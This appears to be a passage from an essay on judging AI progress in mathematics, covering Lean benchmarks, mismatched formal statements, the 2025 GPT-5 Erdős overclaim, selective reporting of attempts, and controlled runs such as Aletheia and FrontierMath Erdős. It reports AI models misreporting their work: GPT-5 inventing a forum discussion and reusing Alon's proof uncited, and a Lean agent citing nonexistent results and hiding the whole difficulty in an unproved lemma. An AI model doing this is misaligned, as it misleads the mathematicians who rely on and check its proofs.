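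Even a routine argument can be long in Lean. One exercise in the current version of FormalProofBench is to find a bounded continuous function on the positive reals that tends to 0 but whose p-th power has an infinite integral for every p > 0. The function 1/log(x + 2) works, because any power of the logarithm eventually grows more slowly than x, and the integral of 1/x is infinite. The accepted proof shown in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) is 66 lines long.

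The difficulty is greater when Mathlib lacks the necessary theory. For a result in algebraic geometry from Robin Hartshorne's textbook, the specialised system Aristotle first wrote about 450 lines of supporting material on dimension. Some questions can't be stated without such work. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that Mathlib had elliptic curves but neither of the two quantities that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture equates. Lean tests therefore favour subjects that Mathlib covers well. In *Formal Conjectures*, over half of the statements are in number theory or combinatorics.

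### From 33.5% to the top of the scale

Vals AI, the testing company behind FormalProofBench, maintains a leaderboard for the test under the name ProofBench. On October 29, 2026, four systems had a score of 100%: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialised prover from the company Logical Intelligence. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5 each had 99%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed less than six minutes and 56 cents per problem.

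The rise from 33.5% to 100% in seven months compares scores from different versions of the test, which Vals AI warns are not comparable. The leaderboard now uses version 1.1, which has 100 private problems. Most of the improvement is still real, because on the same version 1.1 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scores 26% and Gemini 4 Argon scores 99%.

A perfect score on 100 problems has a Wilson interval of about 96% to 100%, and the test can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. It also doesn't measure how they would do on unfamiliar mathematics. The Lean statements are private, but many of the exercises come from well-known textbooks, so a model may have seen their solutions in ordinary prose.

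Low scores on the leaderboard need careful interpretation, as high ones do. DeepSeek V4 scores 16% because it usually uses all 40 of its turns without submitting a proof. Nearly every proof it does submit is correct. The harness warns models as their turns run out and offers only the submission tool on the last turn.

The rules for accepting proofs also affect the results slightly. Vals AI accepts proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a goal by running compiled code, so those proofs rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. An earlier version of the grader rejected them, and the change altered the result of one problem for each of seven models. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise testers to forbid or restrict the tactic because known compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements.

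### When the formal statement is not the intended problem

All 100 private problems on the leaderboard now have an accepted proof, so all their formal statements can be proved. Some of the statements could still be easier than the exercises they came from. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the question in English, so a person has to do that.

A definition in *Formal Conjectures* shows how easily the two can differ. It was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and the first version required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are zero. The coefficients of x + 1, for example, are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Since 0 is even, no polynomial could meet the definition.

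Under the original definition, no polynomial could satisfy the condition "all coefficients of f are odd", so any theorem that assumed it would have been true regardless of its conclusion. Lean would correctly have accepted a proof of such a theorem. The maintainers corrected the definition to cover only the coefficients up to the polynomial's degree.

A reader who doesn't know Lean's conventions would probably miss this kind of error. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Division by zero also gives 0. A formula copied exactly from a textbook can mean something different under these rules.

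*Formal Conjectures* has fixed 291 mismatches. Almost half misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a hypothesis, and about a third came from Lean's conventions. A later audit of the 100-problem test found at least 14 statements that did not match their sources. Seven were at least as hard as intended. Four were impossible to prove, making the highest possible score 96%, and three were weaker than intended, so at most three successes were undeserved. The effect on the test's scores was therefore small.

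Older tests can have worse problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements from four collections that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals; after the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Unprovable statements make a model look worse than it is, while statements that are too weak make it look better, and a single collection can contain both. The reviewers of FormalProofBench compared each formal statement with the English problem and a written proof, which should catch many such faults.

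Even a reasonable formal statement may not be the problem people have in mind. In November 2025, Aristotle produced a Lean proof for number 124 in the online catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In the discussion Nguyễn opened, Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, explained that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which appeared in two problem collections in 1997, while the harder version from the original paper seemed to remain unsolved. The proof was correct, but someone had to know the sources to tell which version it proved.

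### One accepted proof and the failures behind it

Once someone has confirmed the formal statement and the axioms, a Lean proof that the software accepts shows that the theorem is true, apart from the small risk of a fault in the software. Nobody has to read the proof to trust the result. Automated grading can't give the same certainty.

However, the kernel checks only the proof it is given and keeps no record of earlier attempts. An accepted proof may be the only success in hundreds of tries, and readers can't tell unless the user also publishes the failures.

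AlephProver's perfect score has a milder history of this kind, known only because Vals AI published it. On the first run, with a limit of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, the system solved 99 problems and left its proof of the Hartshorne result incomplete. Three more tries at that problem under the same limits also failed. Logical Intelligence then asked for a much larger budget, and the next run solved all 100 problems, spending $113 on the one that had failed four times. The larger budget probably made the difference, rather than luck. The four failures don't make the final proof less correct, but they matter to a user who can spend only $75 on a problem.

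Some public rankings leave out failures by design. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard ranks systems by how many hard problems they have solved, using proofs that participants submit. It lists 264 solved problems for the top system, Axiom Prover. Each proof has passed a strict check, but the total doesn't show how many attempts it took.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about AI mathematics should come with a record of the tools, computing resources and human help used, because the proof file doesn't include this information. Tests with fixed problem lists, such as FormalProofBench and Epoch AI's Lean-based test on 68 open Erdős problems, also show which problems a model failed to solve.

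## The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems

Announcements that an AI system has solved an open problem rarely include the problems it failed to solve. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but mathematicians had already solved them years earlier. Others corrected the mistake within days, but the questions it raised also apply to the genuine results of 2026.

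### What "open" means on the Erdős website

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, many of them in number theory and combinatorics. He scattered them through papers and letters and offered prizes for some, from $10 to thousands of dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Thomas Bloom began collecting them in 2023 for his own use and put the list online. At the end of October 2025, the list had 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open.

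In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that calling an Erdős problem "open" roughly means that at least one professional searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Both the problems and their solutions are scattered across the literature. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students, then eventually found that it had been solved in a 1976 paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", a title that could describe hundreds of other papers.

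### What GPT-5 found

The episode began with problem 339. A set of natural numbers is an additive basis of order r if every large enough integer is a sum of at most r of its elements. The squares, for example, are a basis of order 4. The question is whether the sums of exactly r distinct elements of such a basis must make up a positive fraction of all integers. The problem appeared in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, so checking them by hand would take a very long time. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem's web page, and it found a published solution on the first try.

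Sawhney and Sellke then ran the same search on every problem marked open, roughly 700 in all. Each prompt contained a link or screenshot and an instruction to look for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They automated many of the queries and used GPT-5 to filter the replies. The searches turned up published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others. GPT-5 sometimes overrated a partial result, but Sawhney and Sellke never caught it citing a nonexistent paper as a solution.

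Some of these solutions were hard to find. Problem 1043 asks whether, for every polynomial f with leading coefficient 1, the region of the complex plane where |f(z)| ≤ 1 has a projection of length at most 2 onto some line. For f(z) = z the region is a disc of diameter 2, so every projection has length exactly 2. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no by giving a region whose projections are all longer than 2.386. He put this in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found the remark and translated the German proofs.

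In another case, GPT-5 had to supply a step itself. Problem 750 asks for a graph that needs infinitely many colours but in which every set of m vertices contains at least (1/2 − ε)m vertices with no edges between them. For a fixed ε, an older paper had built a graph in which any m vertices include at least (1 − ε)m that can be coloured with two colours. GPT-5 noticed that the larger of the two colour classes has at least (1 − ε)m/2 vertices, which is more than the problem requires. The deduction is easy, but an ordinary search engine could not have made it.

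GPT-5 also helped solve problem 848, and that solution was new mathematics. Sawhney and Sellke combined a new idea from the model with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's website.

### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

Sellke's post about the searches was accurate. It described ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had "all been open for decades".

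Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that he personally hadn't known about. The Decoder reports that most of the original posts disappeared and that the researchers admitted the mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

Weil's word "found" would have been correct if readers had taken it to mean "located", but he also called the problems "previously unsolved", which was false and ruled out that reading. Sellke's wording differs from Weil's by only a few words, but it describes a useful literature search, while Weil's describes ten research results.

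The phrase "open for decades" would have been misleading even if nobody had solved the problems. It only gives a problem's age, but readers tend to take it to mean that experts tried for decades and failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a paper on a test built from these problems, Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known methods. Others, such as the unit distance conjecture, had been the subject of many papers.

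Similar mistakes have happened since. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had made this mistake twice and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

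Ten days later, the pair got a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Bloom, Terence Tao and others have begun to report on the site when their literature searches find nothing. A failed search makes a forgotten solution less likely, though it doesn't prove that the problem is open.

### What announcements leave out

In a post on January 17, 2026, Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the reluctance to disclose negative results one of the biggest statistical biases in judging AI tools (Tao, 2026). Someone who tries an open problem with AI and makes no progress has little reason to report it, and if they do, the report is less likely to spread. Tao praised a public record of successes and failures started by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, which at the time showed a success rate of one or two percent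 on Erdős problems.

Tao returned to the subject in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. The written version, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that most of the evidence about AI's abilities has not come from controlled conditions. Besides reporting bias and commercial incentives, it lists four things that announcements often leave out:

- the number of attempts
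- the amount of human help
- the computing power used
- how much of the solution was already in the literature.

The essay also contains a template for claims about AI and mathematics, in which "some" tools, at "some" expense and with "some" supervision, accomplish "some" tasks with "some" success rate. People who disagree about whether AI can do research mathematics may simply have filled in each "some" differently.

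The number of attempts matters even when each person tries only once. Suppose a system has a 1.5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If a hundred people try it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78%. A successful user can then truthfully report that the system solved the problem on the first try. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concedes that nobody can expect a full count of such attempts, because anyone with access to a model can try a problem.

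Human help is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the final proof. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each solution, and repeated this until a workable one emerged. They were doing by hand what a software harness automates, so a reader who only pastes the same problem into a chat window will probably get worse results.

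*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes a case that involves both human help and an existing solution. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5, in effect, how many graphs on the same n vertices are needed so that every set of two or more vertices contains an odd number of edges in at least one graph. For three vertices, one triangle is enough, since each pair has one edge and the whole set has three. Four vertices need two graphs, because a single graph would have to contain all six possible edges to give each pair an odd number, and the full set would then have an even number.

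GPT-5 first claimed that the answer was about n. It gave several faulty arguments and made up a forum discussion in which one of the two researchers had supposedly received that answer. When they objected, it produced a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 (rounded down) graphs are needed. The researchers found a construction that matches this bound, then learned that Noga Alon had published the same result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of the lower bound. GPT-5 had probably reproduced Alon's argument without citing him. An announcement of only the final proof would have left out the failed arguments, the researchers' objections and Alon's paper.

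### How selective publicity changes the visible success rate

Let p be the true share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that people publicise and b the share of failures that they publicise. Then the share of successes among the attempts that the public hears about is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose the success rate is 1.5%, in the middle of Tao's range for January 2026, and people publicise 90% of successes and 1% of failures. Then 10,000 attempts would produce 150 successes, 135 of them public, and 9,850 failures, about 98 of them public. About 58% of the public reports would be successes, almost 40 times the true rate.

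The visible odds of success are the true odds multiplied by a/b, so only the ratio of a to b matters. In this example, a success is 90 times as likely as a failure to become public. If people publicised 10% of failures instead of 1%, the visible share would drop to 12%, still eight times the true rate. If they publicised no failures, the visible share would be 100% whatever the true rate was. Calculating p from the visible share requires knowing a/b, which nobody knows for open problems.

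The number of announcements is also a poor measure of progress, because if people make ten times as many attempts with the same system, they will publicise about ten times as many successes.

The formula assumes that everyone can tell a success from a failure, which wasn't true in October 2025. If users mistake 1% of the 9,850 failures for successes and announce 90% of those, they add about 89 false announcements to the 135 genuine ones, so 40% of the announced solutions are wrong or already known. According to Tao's essay, the Erdős website already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, a substantial number of which no expert has volunteered to check.

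Publicity can also give a misleading picture of which problems suit AI. In January 2026, The Decoder reported Tao's observation that the solutions with the most AI involvement tended to be the simplest, partly because of a selection effect. An automated system can work through hundreds of obscure problems with little effort, so it will find the easy ones that people have neglected. Mathematicians who choose one hard problem are more likely to work on it with a model.

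### Failures that go viral

On routine questions, the bias usually makes models look less reliable than they are, because people rarely post correct answers to homework exercises but enjoy sharing ridiculous mistakes. Suppose a model answers 98% of such questions correctly, and users post one in 10,000 correct answers and one in 100 wrong ones. The same formula gives a visible success share of 33%, so someone who saw only these posts would think the model usually fails.

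The October episode was itself a failure that became prominent through publicity, but what failed was the announcement. In a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier" and wrote that GPT-5 had simply scraped answers off the internet. That fairly described some of the ten cases, but it left out the deduction for problem 750 and the new idea for problem 848. In any case, ten successful literature searches are not evidence of how well or badly GPT-5 proves theorems. Some of the most quoted critics also worked for OpenAI's competitors, so commercial incentives affected both the original claim and the mockery.

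Dismissals also go out of date quickly. In the same collection as Sawhney and Sellke's account, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in November 2025 that language models had been useful to him but had not yet made a decisive contribution to his research. About half a year later, he said that if a human had submitted an OpenAI model's solution of the unit distance problem to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Both judgements were reasonable at the time, but they were about different models.

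The settings matter too. Kelly and colleagues found GPT-6.2 Astra much less consistent at low reasoning effort. A screenshot of a mistake by a free or fast version is therefore weak evidence about how the same company's best model performs when given time to work, and an anecdote that doesn't name the model, date and setting can't support a general conclusion.

### The solved problems of 2026

Some of the 2026 results are on problems that many mathematicians had seriously tried to solve. The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than n. On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős's conjecture allows, using methods from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.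 Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper and gave a simpler version.

In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is a nonzero constant. A counterexample of this kind is easy to check by computing the determinant and showing that two different points have the same image.

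On August 1, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, on problems where the main result had not improved for at least a decade. It estimated that each had cost under $2,000, based on the prices of a public model. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that there was no information on how many other problems had cost $2,000 and remained unsolved. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. The rumour is unconfirmed, but if 500 attempts had cost $2,000 each, the total would have been $1 million, or $100,000 per result, which is 50 times OpenAI's figure.

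OpenAI's next release was much larger. On October 6, it published 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it said it had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%.

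| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The first rate is the easiest to calculate from news reports, but it counts partial results as successes. The third is too low as an estimate of solved problems, because OpenAI was still adding Lean proofs. By October 10, it had also withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, written after a month of checking by mathematicians, describes the results as ranging from Fields Medal level to simply wrong. (The Fields Medal is the highest honour in mathematics.)

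A success rate of 6% on thousands of open problems would have seemed implausibly high a year earlier, but the rate depends on how OpenAI compiled the list. The solutions covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics, or 18%, three times the rate for the whole list. Some of the solutions also depend on one another. For example, the proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a rational solution uses two other papers from the release, so an error in one of them could invalidate more than one result.

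The release gave more information about computing power and human help than earlier ones did. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing power for the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but this average covers only problems with a result. If the problems without one also took three hours each, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 51 hours per full solution. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't check how much the wording of the prompts contributed to the other proofs.

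One paper in the release concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that every real part is exactly 1/2. The model proved, in 199 pages and in Lean, that none is above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none is below 1/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The largest possible real part limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x. Ignoring smaller factors, the error is at most x^(7/8) under the new theorem and x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For x = 10^24, these limits are 10^21 and 10^12.

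In November 2026, within two months of the October theorem, a proof obtained with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. The October theorem was therefore not the limit of what AI could prove about the zeta function.

### What one proof shows about the system that produced it

A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an AI system would still be correct however many attempts came before it. It would also refute any claim that AI systems can't help to solve the deepest problems in mathematics, or can only repeat published solutions. A single success is enough because it shows that a system can do at least that much with the time, tools and human help available to it, though a later run or a better model may go further.

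A single success provides very little information about how often the system would succeed again. If a company announces one solution that came from one attempt, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate on that problem runs from about 21% to 100%. If the solution came from 1,000 attempts, the interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.6%. These intervals don't overlap, even though the theorem and proof could be identical in both cases.

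A success rate on one kind of problem also doesn't carry over to another. The best public models scored around 90% or slightly higher on FrontierMath Tier 4 at the time, and he wrongly concludes from this that AI can solve the generic well-defined research problem 90% of the time. Tier 4 checks only final answers to questions that are already solved. By OpenAI's own count, its October model fully solved about 6% of the open problems it received.

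For the same reason, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't establish a success rate for coursework. A system that can produce it has almost certainly learned the complex analysis in a qualifying examination. But a student who asks for one proof gets one answer, possibly from a cheaper model at a lower setting and without a Lean check. Measuring how often such answers contain a fatal gap requires a count of ordinary attempts that includes the failures.

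## Erdős problems with every attempt counted

A few groups have counted their failures on open problems as well as their successes. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven's public record of attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of one or two percent in January 2026, with the successes concentrated among easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

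The same article reports that Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, a result Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. Within weeks, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) listed 281 among the problems that AI had solved but that turned out to have solutions in the literature already. Tao had found the model's proof "rather different" from earlier ones, so it was probably more than a copy. The attempt counts as a success at proving the theorem but a failure at solving an open problem.

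### Aletheia's 700 problems

From December 2 to 9, 2025, Feng and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or Korean and American universities, ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's website. Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, writes proofs in ordinary prose. Its own automated checker passed 212 of the responses as possibly correct.

A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then narrowed these to 27 that deserved a closer look. They worked quickly and accepted that some judgements would be wrong. Specialists examined the 27 and consulted outside experts when they couldn't tell whether a correct solution was new.

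| Stage | Responses | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly correct, according to Aletheia's checker | 212 | 30.3% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, for all or part of a problem | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new, for a whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

The mathematicians could grade 200 of the 212 responses and found that 137 of them, or 68.5%, were fundamentally flawed. The checker may not have been especially lenient. If all 488 responses it rejected were wrong, it accepted 137 of 625 wrong responses, or 22%, which is lower than the rate for any grader in QEDBench. Most of the responses it accepted were still wrong because so few of all the responses were correct. Nobody graded the 488, so Aletheia may also have produced correct proofs that its checker rejected.

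Of the 63 technically correct responses, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often one with a trivial solution. A few of these problems contained copying errors or omissions, on the website or in Erdős's papers. More often, Aletheia used the wrong meaning of a technical term because its prompt didn't include the conventions explained on Bloom's site.

"Convolution", for example, combines two functions on the positive integers and has two standard meanings in number theory. Additive convolution sums over pairs of numbers that add up to n, and Dirichlet convolution sums over pairs that multiply to n. If both functions always equal 1, the additive version at n = 6 is 5, for the pairs from 1 + 5 to 5 + 1, and the Dirichlet version is 4, for 1 × 6, 2 × 3, 3 × 2 and 6 × 1. A valid proof about one can be irrelevant to a question about the other. Some of the 50 might have become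 real successes with a better prompt, so the 1.9% partly reflects how the team set up the run.

Problem 75 shows how hard these cases can be to spot. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem, and the website had copied the statement accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated his question in that paper.

### How many of the thirteen were new

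Aletheia had found published solutions to five of the 13 remaining problems. One was problem 333, which Barreto announced as solved on Christmas morning. Aletheia had identified the earlier solution about two weeks before, and Feng and colleagues used this finding to correct the announcement.

For three others, Aletheia worked out a proof, and the team later found one in the literature. The answer to problem 1089 appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled a question of Erdős. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team read Aletheia's reasoning logs and saw no sign that it had looked these solutions up, but it might have absorbed them in training, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

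That leaves five results that seemed new. Three of them each settled only one part of a problem with several parts. The other two completely solved problems 652 and 1051, though the solution to 652 follows immediately from published theorems. The team judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The solution to 1051 was the most substantial. Mathematicians worked with AI to generalise it into a paper, which the system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) later turned into 8,513 lines of Lean.

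Searching for earlier solutions took more work than checking the proofs. The team at one point counted nine new results, and the number fell to five without anyone finding a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues warn that even five is an upper bound. *LeanMarathon* and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* both credit Aletheia with four.

Reports of this one run can therefore give very different success rates. *LeanMarathon* cites 6.5%, which is 13 out of the 200 graded responses and leaves out the 488 problems on which Aletheia's own checker found nothing worth showing. Jiang and colleagues argue that even 13 out of 700 is not a rate of successful proofs, because it mixes proofs with literature searches and because some of the 700 problems were already solved. The best figure for how often Aletheia completely solved a previously unsolved problem is two in 700, or perhaps slightly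 more if the problems with known solutions are left out of the total.

### Nine of 353 Lean statements

Aletheia's team had to read about 200 prose proofs to find 13 useful ones. Another Google DeepMind team avoided most of this reading by requiring proofs in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements then available in *Formal Conjectures*. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted proofs and revised them using Lean's error messages. A cheaper model ranked the unfinished drafts, and the agent built on the more promising ones. It stopped after 3,000 rounds if it had no proof.

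The agent resolved nine of the Erdős statements, or 2.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1.3% to 4.8%. It proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or 9%. Problems described as open vary widely in difficulty, as the difference between these rates illustrates.

Adamczewski and Bloom count seven Erdős problems among the nine statements, because *Formal Conjectures* splits some problems into parts and includes variants. They consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

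The first part of problem 741 is one of the ambiguous cases. It concerns the set A + A of all sums of two members of A. Suppose A + A has positive density. Can A always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density? The natural density of a set is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to it. If the share never settles, the set has no natural density, but it still has an upper and a lower density, the highest and lowest levels that the share keeps approaching. The agent showed that the answer is no for natural density and yes for upper density. Lean accepted both proofs, and a person had to decide which one answered Erdős's question. The question is still open for lower density.

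Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at the best drafts for a random sample of the problems that the agent failed to solve. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when prompted not to. It also cited "established results" that don't exist. A referee might miss either flaw in a prose proof, but Lean does not accept an incomplete proof.

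The team put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but this doesn't include finding out which problems were within reach. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each resolved statement.

A follow-up experiment has a similar limitation. The team gave a simpler agent 100 separate attempts at each of the nine resolved statements. This agent also proved all nine, though at a higher cost on the harder ones. But the first agent had already shown that these problems were solvable, so the experiment doesn't show how the simpler agent would have done on the other 344.

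### FrontierMath Erdős

The best-controlled test of this kind is FrontierMath Erdős, which the research organisation Epoch AI published with Thomas Bloom in September 2026. Bloom picked 68 conjectures in advance from the 652 problems still open on his website. He chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult, and whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI reports his rough estimate that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August 2026.

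Some of the conjectures are related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of integers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new idea might settle several. Three come from one question, the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the test has one conjecture for each value. A model that proved one of these would also disprove the other two and could raise its score by more than four percentage points.

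Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. It can write and run code, delegate work to copies of itself and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It has no internet access or human help. The test therefore specifies several things that Tao found missing from most announcements, including the number of attempts and the cost.

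| Model | Resolved | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 of 68 | 3% | 0.8% to 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% | 0% to 5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% | 0% to 5% |

GPT-6 Astra proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. The problem is about how many primes divide at least one sum of two different members of a set of n positive integers. For {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the number of primes is at least a constant times log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster than log n. GPT-6 Astra proved that it is at least a constant times √n. For a million integers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000.

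GPT-6 Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 74, in 15 hours and for $218. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be coloured with two colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The problem concerns infinite graphs that are almost bipartite, in the sense that deleting a few edges among any n vertices makes that part of the graph bipartite, and the number of deletions needed grows very slowly with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly this number grows, some of these graphs need infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra showed that if it grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice.

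The intervals overlap, so the benchmark run by itself is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four models at problems like these.

### The third resolution and its price

GPT-6 Astra resolved a third conjecture during the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score because of its cost. OpenAI had not yet published prices for the model, so the software calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572.

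Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt at the real prices and counted only the resolutions that had cost $300 or less. The two described above still qualified, but the third was excluded because it had cost $405. They did not need to rerun the failures, because an attempt that failed with nearly twice the intended budget would also have failed with less. The correction lowered the score from 4% to 3%.

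The correction can't fully recreate a run with the right limit. When GPT-6 Astra had spent $300, its budget display showed about $160 spent and $140 left. An accurate display might have led it to finish the third proof sooner, or to rush and fail on one of the others.

The mispricing also makes the reported cost of the run too low. Adamczewski and Bloom put it at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300 each. At the real prices, the 65 failures cost $545 to $572 each, and adding the three resolutions brings the total to about $37,000.

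The excluded result was the most historic of the three. Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to find how small the largest member of a set of n positive integers can be if every subset has a different sum. The first n powers of two work, and the largest of them is 2^(n−1). For n = 4 they are {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra showed that no such fraction exists. The result cost $405, which exceeded the test's $300 limit. The cost doesn't affect the theorem, but the limit has to apply to every result.

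### Repeated attempts at the same conjectures

Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra on the conjectures again, with larger budgets and changes to the setup. They exclude these attempts from the benchmark because some conjectures got more attempts than others. Across these attempts and the original run, the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
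|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
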